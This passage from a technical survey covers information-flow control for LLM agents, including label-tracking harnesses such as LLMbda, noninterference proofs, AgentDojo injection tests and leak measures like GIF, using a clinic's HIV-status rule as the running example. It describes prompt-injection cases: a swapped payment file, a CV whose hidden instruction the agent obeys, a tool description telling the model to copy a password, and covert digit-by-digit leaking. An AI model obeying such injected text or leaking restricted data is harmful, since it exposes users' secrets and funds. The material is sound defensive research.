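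The standard remedy, which Austin and Flanagan introduced in 2009, is to stop the program whenever a prohibited condition is about to change a permitted variable. The program above then stops at line 2 if the patient has HIV and otherwise still offers the first slot, so anyone who notices that a run has stopped can infer the patient's status. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of this size in a single run. But CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and does not track labels. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the loop to repeat the leak and recover a whole secret, one bit at a time.

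### Conversations with labels

LLMbda, a programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for writing harnesses, extends label tracking to the conversation with the model. It is a lambda calculus, a minimal language based on functions, with added commands for talking to a model. Every value has a label, and the conversation has one that combines the labels of all the messages the program has sent. The model's response gets the conversation's label. If the response is code, it runs under that label, so the restriction applies to everything it computes.

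The command `fork` saves a copy of the conversation, runs part of the program, and restores the copy. The command `clear` empties the conversation and removes the restrictions that its messages added. The clinic's program could fork the conversation, send the HIV field to the model, get treatment instructions back, and return to a main conversation that never contained the field. If the main conversation already contains the field, the program can fork it, clear the conversation inside the fork, and choose a slot there from permitted data alone. FIDES and CaMeL build the separation between models into their architecture, while an LLMbda program sets it up wherever needed.

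A conversation can leak a secret through a skipped branch, just as a variable can. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set *x* to true. Finally, the program asks the model for *x*. When the secret is false, the program skips the second message and the conversation keeps its public label, even though the answer reveals the secret. LLMbda therefore stops any program that tries to use a conversation inside a branch whose condition has a stricter label than the conversation, so it stops the example at the second message when the secret is true.

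Tools enforce the clinic's rule with another command, `assert`, which stops the program unless a value's label meets a stated limit. The tool `offer_slot` would first assert that the chosen time's label includes scheduling. When a program branches on prohibited information, LLMbda gives any value chosen inside the branch that branch's label, so the assertion catches the choice between `#first` and `#last` that explicit secrecy allows.

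### Noninterference when runs can vary or stop

A language model's output is usually partly random, and LLMbda sometimes stops a program, so Garby and colleagues needed a definition that allows for both. They call it termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

Consider an observer who can see only data permitted for scheduling. To this observer, two starting points look the same if they differ only in the HIV field. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that runs from those two starting points finish with the visible result *q*. If some runs never finish, the probabilities add up to less than one. Ordinary probabilistic noninterference requires μ = ν. Garby and colleagues require only that μ and ν be compatible, meaning that some ω exists with

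μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1

It must be possible to make both distributions the same just by letting more runs finish. Suppose the assistant picks the first or last slot by a fair coin toss, but the harness stops the run if the patient has HIV and the toss picks the first slot.

| Result | Without HIV (μ) | With HIV (ν) | ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First slot | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
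| Last slot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run stops | 0 | 0.5 | |

These two distributions are compatible. But if the assistant always offered the first slot to patients without HIV and the last slot to patients with it, ω would have to be at least 1 for each of these two results. Its total would be at least 2, so this assistant would not meet the definition.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, and found that this was the wrong definition. The coin-toss assistant shows why it is too strict. Among finished runs, patients with HIV always get the last slot and other patients get it half the time, so the comparison fails, even though LLMbda's own rules can stop a program in this way.

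The same example shows how much the accepted definition tolerates, since every patient with HIV who gets an offer gets the last slot. Garby and colleagues limit this by proving that, for compatible distributions,

½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ (stop(μ) + stop(ν)) ÷ 2

Here stop(μ) and stop(ν) are the probabilities that a run doesn't finish. In the coin-toss example, both sides equal 0.25. If at most 1% of runs don't finish, whatever the patient's HIV status, the two sets of probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on this measure. If every run finishes, they must be identical. The clinic should therefore count missing offers, and show separately that they are rare for patients with and without HIV.

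### The proof that skips

Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program satisfies this definition for every label. With purposes as labels, the theorem covers scheduling, billing and treatment at once. It holds regardless of how good the model's responses are or what the code in them does.

An earlier proof, by Smith and Alpízar, cuts the restricted parts out of a program and analyses what is left. That doesn't work for an agent, because the model writes some of the code during the run. Garby and colleagues instead define a second way of running any program. As soon as a computation's label becomes too strict for the observer to see, the second version skips the computation and puts an empty value in its place. The proof has three parts:

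- Skipping gives each visible result at least as high a probability as the ordinary run does, because a skipped computation can't stop the program.
- Skipping gives the same distribution from both starting points, because it never uses the data in which they differ.
- The probabilities under skipping add up to at most one.

If ω is the distribution under skipping, then μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω, as compatibility requires. In the coin-toss example, the second version skips the branch that stops runs for patients with HIV. Each slot then has probability one half from either starting point, as in the table's last column.

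The theorem also covers programs that relabel untrusted data as trusted, one of the exceptions discussed in the next section. Such relabelling can weaken the protection against injection, but it can't release secrets. The clinic can therefore make an exception for integrity without weakening its purpose restriction, provided that the two parts of the label are independent.

### The interpreter as the harness

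Garby and colleagues wrote the language, its interpreter and all the proofs in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. They proved the theorems about the same interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model, which they believe is a first for a language-model harness. *PerMIT* (2026) uses Lean to check theorems about protecting an agent's memory, but Lean has not checked the paper's written argument that the Lean model matches the system it describes.

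A Lean function must return the same output whenever it gets the same input. Because a language model's output can vary, the interpreter takes an extra input, called an oracle, that supplies the model's response at each step. If the oracle's responses follow the model's probabilities and are independent of one another, the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability that the theory assigns it. In live use, the oracle is a network request to a real model. The proof doesn't cover the code for that request and treats it as an unknown function.

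### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested whether an agent can do useful work under these rules by writing one, called Randori, and running it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The model first writes its code against a simulated bank, where it can retry after errors without reading any untrusted data. Only the finished program runs on the real accounts. This design avoids CaMeL's untracked retry loop.

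The researchers paired 16 user tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times on each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. Both failures were on the same pair, with GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent's program had marked the contents as trusted, so the checks let the payment through. About two-thirds of the pairs were easy to resist because the attack needed a tool that would never appear in the program for the user's task.

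The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks. Each figure comes from 48 runs and has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 25 percentage points.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randori, checks on | 75% | 65% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38% | 38% |

Randori with its checks on does about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. The comparison with CaMeL's checks on is less fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its programs can mark untrusted data as trusted. When they could not do so, Randori's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%. These tests again concern injection. For a purpose restriction, the evidence for LLMbda is the theorem. Nobody has measured how many of a clinic's tasks an agent could still complete with one field restricted.

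### Memory between conversations

An agent may save a value today and use it next week, so labels have to last as long as the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a harness that stores each result with its label. When a later task begins, the model that writes the plan sees a description of each stored result but not its value. It writes the whole plan before any tool runs, and a checker then follows the labels through both the data and the conditions. If the clinic's assistant saved treatment instructions under {treatment, billing}, a later plan could send them to the patient again but could not use them to choose a slot. With the checks, the agent completed 29% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 53%, mainly because many tasks legitimately require acting on outside data.

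*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits what the agent saves. For example, if a user asks whether they have a meeting reminder, the agent may need to read a notification that includes a phone number and an address, but it should keep only the yes-or-no answer in memory. A small language model reads the request and proposes what the task needs, and ordinary code turns that proposal into a fixed program that determines what the agent can keep.

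Chen and colleagues prove a property they call purpose noninterference, which means that if two notifications agree on everything the program uses for its outputs, the agent saves the same facts from both. In 1,200 tests, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks while meeting the privacy requirement, compared with 55.8% for the best alternative that also scored highly on privacy. But the proof takes the compiled program as given, so if the small model wrongly listed HIV status as necessary for scheduling, the agent could save it and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also doesn't cover effects outside memory, such as a slot offer.

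### Reviewing a tool before deployment

Checking every tool call is a burden, so a clinic might hope to drop the checks for a tool it has reviewed carefully. Li and colleagues prove that some kinds of review can't justify this. They consider a mail tool that has plain-English instructions for writing a message and code that always sends whatever text the model writes. The instructions in a harmless version tell the model to use a fixed template, while those in a malicious version tell it to copy in a password. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart.

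The theorem assumes that the review gives the same verdict on a safe version and a leaking version of the tool, and that the attacker can produce a situation in which the leaking version leaks. A reviewer who never wrongly drops a check must then keep the check for both versions, because the same verdict leads to the same decision, and dropping the check would allow the leak.

In the clinic, the tool might be a scheduling add-on whose code passes the model's chosen time to `offer_slot`. One version of its instructions asks for the earliest suitable time, and another asks the model to put patients with HIV last. The code is the same in both versions, so reviewing it can't justify dropping the purpose check. The theorem doesn't apply to evidence that distinguishes the versions. If the code always picked the earliest slot and ignored the model, the clinic could prove this with the methods in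 the previous section and drop the check.

A tool can also read restricted data and act on it in a single call. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. If the harness checks the label only as it stands before the call, it will approve the email and record the ledger read afterwards. Their harness works out in advance which label the call would produce. A tool that looks up the patient's record and books a slot in one step needs the same check.

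PACE, the harness that Li and colleagues built, checks each call just before it runs, but they state that it does not establish noninterference. A refusal can reveal information, and the harness can fail to track a value that the model has reworded. They also tested a more permissive version than the one their strongest theorems cover, so the low rate of successful attacks in those tests is not evidence for the theorems.

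### What the proofs assume

Every system here depends on correct labels. A referral letter that mentions the diagnosis, for example, needs the same label as the HIV field. Kravchenko and colleagues list what a deployment has to trust, including the checking code, the declared behaviour of each tool, and anything authorized to approve an exception.

LLMbda's proof also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, but a real calendar is a separate system that keeps a record of the agent's actions. Suppose the assistant books a blood test for a patient's HIV treatment. The harness allows the booking because it is for treatment. If the calendar later returns the booking with a label that permits its use for scheduling, the model can use it to choose the patient's next slot. Tools that write data therefore have to store its labels too.

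The model must be the same in both runs the proof compares, and its responses may depend only on the conversation and chance. A provider that carried information from one conversation into another would break this assumption, as would a clinic that kept retraining the model on its patients' full records.

The proofs also leave out timing. Costa and colleagues exclude both timing and the size of network packets, and LLMbda's theorem covers only a run's result and final conversation.

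## Allowing and limiting necessary exceptions

The harnesses in the previous section would stop the clinic's assistant from checking whether a patient needs a morning slot for a blood sample, because the answer depends on the HIV field. Without an exception, the assistant may offer an afternoon slot that is no use to the patient. A controlled release is an explicit exception that lets some restricted information influence an action. The prover then has to show that no other restricted information influences it.

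### What, who, where and when

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts definitions of controlled release by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when it happens. They first published this scheme in 2005. For the blood sample, the clinic could answer these four questions as follows.

| Question | The clinic's answer |
| --- | --- |
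| What? | One yes-or-no value, *r*, which is "yes" if the patient's HIV treatment requires a slot before noon |
| Who? | The clinic's treatment rules compute *r*; the patient's message and the language model can't change them |
| Where? | Only in the function that passes *r* from the treatment step to the scheduling step |
| When? | Only while a laboratory order is open |

A policy that covers only one of these questions can fail. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The policy limits what the shop reveals but not who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits with each purchase and collect the whole number.

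Sabelfeld and Myers defined the "what" part precisely as delimited release. In the clinic, it requires two runs to produce the same slot if their inputs differ only in the HIV field and both have the same *r*. For a patient with no open laboratory order, *r* is "no" whatever the HIV field contains, so ordinary noninterference applies.

When *r* differs between the two runs, the definition places no condition on the slots. An assistant that offered 16:30 to everyone whose *r* is "yes" would satisfy the definition, even though the samples would miss the laboratory's deadline. The clinic therefore needs a second rule for how the scheduler uses *r*. For example, it could require the earliest free slot before noon if *r* is "yes" and the earliest free slot otherwise. Code for such a simple rule is easy to verify with the methods for finished programs.

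The released value can also reveal more about the field than a reader would expect from its name. Suppose the clinic set *r* to "yes" for every patient with HIV and "no" for everyone else. Changing the HIV field would then always change *r*, so the definition would allow any use of the field. Sabelfeld and Sands note that if a program may release a reversible function of a secret, delimited release also lets it publish the secret itself. A reviewer should therefore check how much of the field someone could work out from *r*.

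Sabelfeld and Sands also propose checks on the definitions. Adding an exception should never make a compliant program fail, and an exception should not hide a different leak. A definition that stopped comparing runs after the first release would fail the second check, because the assistant could release *r* once for a blood sample and then use the HIV field to choose every later slot.

### Relabelling in LLMbda

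Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a language for agents in which each exception is an explicit command. In one of their examples, an agent answers an email and puts a category, such as "general", in the subject line. The category is untrusted because a quarantined model picks it after reading the email, but the email tool accepts only trusted subject lines. The command `endorse` relabels the category as trusted so that the agent can send the reply.

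A label in LLMbda has separate parts for integrity and confidentiality. An endorsed value takes its integrity from the label the program requests but keeps its original confidentiality. Endorsing a secret password as trusted therefore leaves it secret. The result also inherits the restrictions of the surrounding code. The value stays untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the `endorse` command.

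This is why endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, can't release secrets in LLMbda. Garby and colleagues prove this for any number of endorsements by considering an observer who can see data of any integrity but only some levels of confidentiality. Endorsement doesn't change which secrets this observer may see.

The blood sample needs the opposite kind of exception, one that relaxes confidentiality. The theorem applies to any split of the labels into two independent parts, so the clinic could put permission for scheduling in one part and permission for all other purposes in the second. Relabelling *r* for scheduling would leave the guarantees for treatment and billing intact. But the theorem would no longer cover scheduling, so the clinic would have to prove separately that only *r* gets through.

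### Counting what a release can carry

The usual argument for exceptions like the email category is that a choice from a short list can't carry much information. If the program accepts only *n* fixed categories, one release carries at most log₂ *n* bits. With 8 categories, that is 3 bits, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions. An attacker who controls the email can change the category but can't write the subject line.

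This limit applies to each release separately. Ten releases allow 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 different sequences, which is more than the 1,000,000,000 possible nine-digit numbers. A model that had read a nine-digit patient number could therefore write it in base 8 and send one digit in each of ten replies. The clinic also needs a limit on the total number of releases, counted across conversations.

Counting does not protect the HIV field, because a yes or no takes only one bit and a single release can carry three. It is better suited to long secrets, such as passwords and record numbers.

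Garby and colleagues show how to enforce a fixed list with a wrapper around `endorse`. The wrapper relabels the value first and then checks it against the list. If it checked first, the branch would depend on an untrusted value, and the relabelling inside that branch would have no effect. A second wrapper marks each endorsed value so that the program can't again endorse it or anything derived from it. This prevents an attacker's text from becoming trusted code that makes its own endorsements, but it doesn't limit the number of separate releases.

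The paper leaves a formal proof of the log₂ *n* limit for the wrapper to future work. The limit also doesn't help with the values its banking agent most needs to endorse, which are account numbers and payment amounts from a file, because these have no short list of options. The justification for trusting them is that the user asked the agent to pay the bill in that file.

### Compiling the exception from the user's request

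The clinic can write the rule for *r* once, but a personal assistant gets a different request each time. Purpose IR, Chen and colleagues' system for limiting what an agent saves, derives the exception from each request. It distinguishes the evidence the agent may read from the results it may keep.

In the meeting-reminder example, the notification's sender, time, office location, phone number and message are all evidence, and the yes-or-no answer is the only result.

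The small language model that processes the request never receives the notification, so the notification's text can't influence its proposal. The compiler, which is ordinary code, turns the proposal into a loop-free graph of typed steps. For the request "Send the meeting link and meeting time to my assistant", the graph has four steps.

| Step | Operation | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
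| 1 | Get a value | The observed messages | The meeting link |
| 2 | Get a value | The observed messages | The meeting time |
| 3 | Compose | Results of steps 1 and 2 | A record with both |
| 4 | Act | Result of step 3 | A message to the assistant |

Only the first steps of a graph, called leaves, can read the raw data. Later steps receive only typed results. Only designated steps called sinks, here step 4, can release results from the graph. The compiler rejects broad targets such as "notification" or "message body", so each leaf's target must be a specific fact. If the messages contain two conflicting links, the leaf returns nothing.

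Chen and colleagues prove two properties of the facts that the agent saves. The first, release confinement, means that every saved fact comes from a sink and that all its sources are facts the graph authorises for that sink. The proof follows the arrows backwards from the saved fact. Each step uses only fixed values and the results of earlier steps, so the path must end at a fixed value or an authorised leaf.

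The second property is purpose noninterference. Write *C*ᵥ(*O*) for the result of step *v* on observation *O*. Two observations are equivalent for a program *P* if every leaf that leads to a sink gives the same result on both:

*O*₁ ≡ₚ *O*₂ if and only if *C*ᵥ(*O*₁) = *C*ᵥ(*O*₂) for every such leaf *v*

The theorem guarantees that equivalent observations lead to the same saved facts. The proof goes through the graph in order. The leaves agree by assumption. Each later step is deterministic, so its output agrees if all its inputs do. The sinks therefore agree, and the agent saves facts only from the sinks.

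### How much purpose noninterference guarantees

The theorem has the same form as delimited release, with the leaves defining what the agent may release. Its strength therefore depends on the program. Suppose the clinic's request compiles to a program with one leaf, which gets the type of visit. If the leaf reads the visit type correctly, two records that differ only in the HIV field are equivalent, and the agent saves the same facts from both. If the program also has a leaf that gets HIV status, the two records are no longer equivalent, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. If the leaves together extracted every field, only identical records would be equivalent, and the theorem would guarantee little more than that the program is deterministic.

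A faulty leaf causes a similar problem. Suppose the code that gets the visit type returns "long visit" for every patient with HIV. The leaf gives different results on the two records, so the records are again not equivalent and the theorem still holds. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each leaf returns what its name describes.

A prover can close this gap by starting from the clinic's own relation, which pairs records that differ only in the HIV field. If the prover shows that every leaf gives the same result for both records in each pair, the two records are equivalent under ≡ₚ, and the theorem then guarantees ordinary noninterference for the saved facts. The leaf code is deterministic, so the methods for finished programs apply to it. The guarantee wouldn't cover formatting or control fields in the saved file, which the theorem allows to differ.

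The 1,200 workflow tests mentioned earlier covered three agent frameworks. Chen and colleagues also tested the system on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of actions that could reveal private information. The table compares the system with no filtering and with a baseline adapted from FIDES, which uses a small model to inspect the data.

| | Workflow cases: private | Task done | Both | PrivacyLens: private | Helpful | Both |
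| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% | 62.5% | 98.8% | 61.7% |
| FIDES baseline | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 95.9% | 37.3% | 34.1% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% | 90.1% | 77.3% |

Removing the rule to save only the sinks' results lowered the privacy rate on the workflow cases from 99.6% to 34.9%. But a flat list of permitted facts did exactly as well as the graph, because none of these cases required the agent to combine several values.

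Purpose IR had the best combined score on PrivacyLens, 10.4 percentage points above the next method, but 13.4% of its actions still failed the privacy check. The model that chose the action received only what the compiled program had released. Unless the judge was wrong or the model guessed, that release must have included the private information, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Chen and colleagues measured compilation separately on 300 requests that combine several facts. With the small model used in the main tests, 293 of the programs passed every structural check, but only 194 matched the intended task. With a 27-billion-parameter model, 288 matched. None of the mistakes released information that the tests counted as private.

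*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* reports a similar limit for its certificates. A certificate can never give an agent more authority than the system's fixed permissions allow, but it confines the agent to the user's request only if it describes that request accurately. The paper identifies the precision of certificates as the main remaining bottleneck.

### Measuring a leak

Sometimes a language model has to read the field and choose an action in the same conversation, and nobody can show that the field has no influence on the action. Quantitative information flow instead measures how large that influence is. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* describes this approach as a way to tolerate the small leaks that are necessary in practice.

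The most common measure uses Shannon entropy, the average uncertainty about a value *X* in bits:

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

As in the work on opacity, the leak is the mutual information, I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*), where *Y* is the output. Smith questions whether this measure gives the right security guarantee. An alternative, min-entropy, depends on the chance of guessing *X* correctly in one try. The min-entropy leak is log₂ of the factor by which seeing *Y* raises that chance.

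The two measures can give very different results. Suppose all nine-digit patient numbers are equally likely. One program reveals which of eight equal groups a number belongs to. Another reveals the whole number if it ends in 0, and otherwise reveals only that it doesn't end in 0.

| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the number afterwards | Min-entropy leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
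| Reveals one of eight groups | 3 bits | 8 in a billion | 3 bits |
| Reveals numbers ending in 0 | 3.1 bits | 1 in 10 | 26.6 bits |

*Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between these measures as a long-standing debate. It also considers attackers who adapt to what they have already seen, which matters whenever an agent answers more than one question.

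Both measures can understate a leak when the secret is a rare condition. If 1% of the clinic's patients have HIV, an assistant that revealed every patient's status would leak an average of only 0.08 bits per patient, which is the field's entire entropy. A limit of 0.1 bits would therefore allow full disclosure. Revealing every status would also raise the chance of guessing a patient's status correctly only from 99% to 100%.

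For a purpose restriction, comparing the two runs directly is safer. The clinic can hold the permitted inputs fixed and limit how much the probability of each slot may change when the HIV field changes. This limit doesn't depend on how common HIV is. If the probabilities don't change at all for any permitted inputs, the assistant has probabilistic noninterference.

### GIF

In *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) measure how information flows through a language model itself. They regard noninterference as too strict for a model, because any token in the prompt may weakly affect any later token. GIF estimates how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output.

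A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. GIF takes a span of the prompt, such as the HIV field, and works as follows:

1. It considers small random changes *U* to the span's embeddings and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The changes follow a normal distribution with variance τ.
2. For each change, the model gives a probability for every possible next token *Y*.
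3. The flow is the mutual information I(*U*; *Y*), which is how much the next token reveals about the random change.

Computing this exactly would require averaging the model's output over every possible change. Štorek and colleagues instead approximate the model near the current prompt by a Gaussian channel, whose output is a linear function of *U* plus normally distributed noise. They choose the channel so that a small change in the span has nearly the same effect on its output distribution as on the model's. The mutual information of the channel has a simple formula:

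GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

Each λᵢ measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in one direction. If no change affects these probabilities, every λᵢ is zero and so is the score.

The main theorem, which the researchers checked in Lean, is that I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + o(τ), where o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as the random changes shrink to zero. The theorem assumes that the model's internal state responds almost linearly to small enough changes.

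In one example, an employer tells an agent to recommend only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One candidate has two years of JavaScript experience and a CV that contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys this instruction. Of the information flowing into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the injected instruction, 27 bits to the employer's instructions and 16 to the rest of the text. A harness could use these scores to detect that untrusted text had the most influence on the decision.

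These bits are not comparable with the 3 bits of an email category because they measure how much the output reveals about random changes to long lists of numbers. By this measure, even a yes-or-no field could score more than one bit.

A low score doesn't show that a field has no effect. Suppose a simplified model represents the HIV field by a number *x*, with 0 for negative and 1 for positive, and offers the last slot with probability

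1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(*x* − 0.5)))

At *x* = 0, this probability is about 0.005%, and small changes in *x* barely affect it. With τ = 0.01, the GIF score is about 0.0001 bits. But at *x* = 1 the probability is above 99.99%, so changing the field from negative to positive almost always changes the slot. GIF misses this because it measures sensitivity at one point, while noninterference compares two points that may be far apart. The score also applies to a single prompt, so low scores on many records would not cover untested records.

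The software adds another approximation by estimating the sum of the λᵢ from random samples. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the estimate that used the least computation ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did (rank correlation 0.957). The scores themselves were less accurate, and the most thorough setting still had a relative error of about 36%. Štorek and colleagues also found that scores from a small stand-in model worked nearly as well for detecting attacks on a model 200 times larger. But the theorem covers only the model that produces the scores, so the stand-in's scores don't give a bound on the flow in the larger model.

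GIF is therefore better for deciding which actions to inspect than for proving compliance. In a test of how well its 50 highest-ranked tokens separated runs that broke a policy from runs that didn't, the average score over six models was 0.91 for prompt injection on AgentDojo and 0.75 for leaks on AgentDAM, a privacy benchmark. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test used labels showing which tokens were malicious or private.

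### When a filter can fail

The clinic may also need a limit on how often a safeguard fails. For example, a detector that removes mentions of HIV from referral letters before the scheduler reads them might sometimes miss one. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute an upper limit on the probability that a whole run breaks the policy.

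Checking each item separately isn't enough. In one of Solko-Breslin and colleagues' examples, a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being sensitive and another a 25% chance. Each would pass a 50% cut-off, but the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%. It would be about 59% if the two were independent, but the researchers don't assume independence because errors in an agent's environment are often related.

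The clinic would first test its detector on letters with known contents. If the detector missed nothing in 1,000 letters, the clinic could be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 0.3%. The chance of at least one miss in ten letters would then be at most about 3%, whether or not the errors are correlated. These limits assume that the test letters resemble the real ones and that nobody can write a letter designed to defeat the detector.

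### Choosing a method

The clinic should aim for an exact proof wherever it can keep the HIV field away from the decision. It can do this for most appointments, because the harness can hide the field from the conversation that chooses the slot.

If the task needs part of the field, the clinic should state an exception and have ordinary code compute the released value, as it does for *r*. The proof must then show that the field affects the slot only through *r*, and that the scheduler uses *r* only as the rule allows. If nobody can write the released value as a function, for example because it is "whatever the model considers relevant", there is nothing definite to prove. The proof does not settle whether the law accepts the exception as necessary.

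The remaining cases, such as a letter that mentions HIV in the same sentence as the reason for the visit, call for a measured bound on the prohibited information's influence. The clinic should report which inputs the bound covers and what it measures, since a few bits can be enough to disclose a diagnosis completely. Even a small influence is a use of the information, so a bound satisfies the restriction only if the people who wrote the rule have agreed to tolerate that much influence.

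One agent can combine all three. Suppose the clinic hides the HIV field, releases *r* and filters the referral letters, and nothing else the scheduler reads depends on HIV status. With 95% confidence in the detector's test results, the clinic could then claim that, over any ten letters, there is at least a 97% chance that HIV status affects the slots only through *r*.

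## Checking an agent from its behaviour

An outside auditor may have neither the agent's code nor its weights, which rules out the proofs described so far. The auditor can still compare the agent's actions with the best plan that ignores the prohibited information, given a log of what the agent saw and did. If allowed to run the agent, the auditor can change that information and see whether the actions change.

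### The Audit algorithm

Under the behaviourist definition, a log must match some optimal strategy for the quotient POMDP. In 2013, Tschantz and colleagues turned this definition into an algorithm called Audit. Audit takes the POMDP *m*, the relation ≡, the agent's initial beliefs β, and a log that lists each action *a* with the observation *o* that followed it.

```
1  build the quotient m/≡
2  find bounds V_low and V_up on its optimal value V*
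3  for each a and o in the log:
4      if Q_up(β, a) < V_low(β), flag the log and stop
5      update β using only the class [o]
6  pass the log
```

V*(β) is the highest expected total reward that an agent with beliefs β can achieve under the quotient. Computing it exactly is often impractical, so line 2 uses an approximate solver that gives lower and upper bounds on it.

Line 4 needs the value of taking the logged action and then acting as well as possible. Audit uses an upper bound on this value:

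Q_up(β, *a*) = R(β, *a*) + γ Σ_C N(β, *a*)(C) × V_up(β_C)

The sum is over all classes C of merged observations. Audit flags an action only if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of the best action.

Suppose the advertising network's log is "lookup, female, ad1", and half its visitors are women. If the solver is exact, the calculation is as follows.

| Logged action | Value under the quotient | Best available | Result |
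| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lookup | 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 7 | Flag |
| ad1 | 6 | 7 | Would also be flagged |

Audit stops at the lookup, but with looser bounds it might not. If the solver can only narrow the best value to between 6.5 and 7.5, the lookup could be worth as much as 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so Audit moves on. Line 5 leaves the beliefs at one half, because "female" and "male" are in the same class. Audit then flags ad1, provided the solver can establish that nothing after an ad earns a reward.

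A network that looked up every visitor and then showed everyone ad2 would get the same flag for its lookup, even though it never used gender to choose an ad.

### What a flag or a pass establishes

Theorem 1 says that Audit is sound: if it flags a log, the agent did not follow an optimal strategy for the quotient, and so violated both the cognitive and the behaviourist definitions. Writing Q* for the true value of the flagged action, the proof is one line:

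Q*(β, *a*) ≤ Q_up(β, *a*) < V_low(β) ≤ V*(β)

A flag has four possible causes:

- The agent pursued another purpose, such as collecting kickbacks from an advertiser.
- It used the prohibited information.
- It planned with a different model from the auditor's, for example one in which ad1 works better.
- It tried to find the best plan and failed.

Tschantz and colleagues consider all four worth investigating. But a flag alone doesn't show that the agent broke a "not for" restriction, because an agent can obey such a restriction by not pursuing the purpose at all.

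For an "only for" restriction, the auditor runs Audit without merging any observations, since the agent may use the information freely for the listed purpose. If the log fails, the auditor can try other plausible purposes, which in healthcare might be billing, research and training. An auditor with enough authority can also make the agent's owner disclose the POMDP used for planning, then use Audit to check whether the disclosed POMDP fits the log.

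By Theorem 2, if the solver is exact, a log that passes shows that the agent satisfied the behaviourist definition, because every logged action was as good as the best one available. But solving POMDPs exactly is undecidable in general. An approximate solver can eventually expose any action that is strictly worse than the best by tightening its bounds, but it may never confirm that two nearly equal actions are equally good. In practice, a pass therefore means only that the solver found nothing wrong. The network that encodes gender in its choice between ad2a and ad2b passes even with an exact solver.

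### Agents that plan imperfectly

An agent built on a language model usually doesn't maximise the auditor's reward exactly. Suppose the clinic's assistant offers a slot slightly worse than the best one in 2% of bookings, at random and regardless of HIV status. In a log of 100 bookings, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Nearly every long log would fail for reasons unrelated to the HIV field.

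If the auditor ignored small shortfalls, it could miss real violations. Showing ad1 to a woman falls short by only 1 out of 7 under the quotient, so an auditor that allowed mistakes of that size would also allow choosing the ad by gender.

Comparing groups is more informative. Tschantz and colleagues suggest it for the tie between ad2a and ad2b, where treating women and men differently shows that the network isn't consistently following either optimal strategy. The clinic's auditor could likewise check whether poor slots go more often to patients with HIV. But those patients may also need different kinds of visit, which could explain a difference in the log. To rule that out, the auditor has to change the HIV field while keeping everything else the same.

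### Experiments on a live system

Suppose the auditor writes to the assistant as an invented patient without HIV and is offered an appointment at 10:00, then sends the same message as a patient with HIV and is offered 16:30. The assistant might have offered the same two times in the same order regardless of either patient's HIV status. The auditor can't return a live system to its earlier state to check.

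*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz et al., 2014) proves that any method that uses only a system's inputs and outputs can be wrong when it reports interference, meaning that secret inputs affect visible outputs. This is because a different system could have produced the same outputs whatever its inputs were. Such a method can also be wrong when it reports noninterference, if the system has at least two possible secret inputs and two possible visible outputs.

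Statistics can make such errors rare. Interference is the same as a causal effect, so an auditor can test for it as a medical researcher tests for the effect of a drug. Under the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, an input has an effect on an output if changing only that input can change the output's probability distribution.

For the clinic, the auditor would create near-identical patients, set the HIV field to positive for a random half, and otherwise treat them all the same. Random assignment makes the two groups unlikely to differ systematically in any other way.

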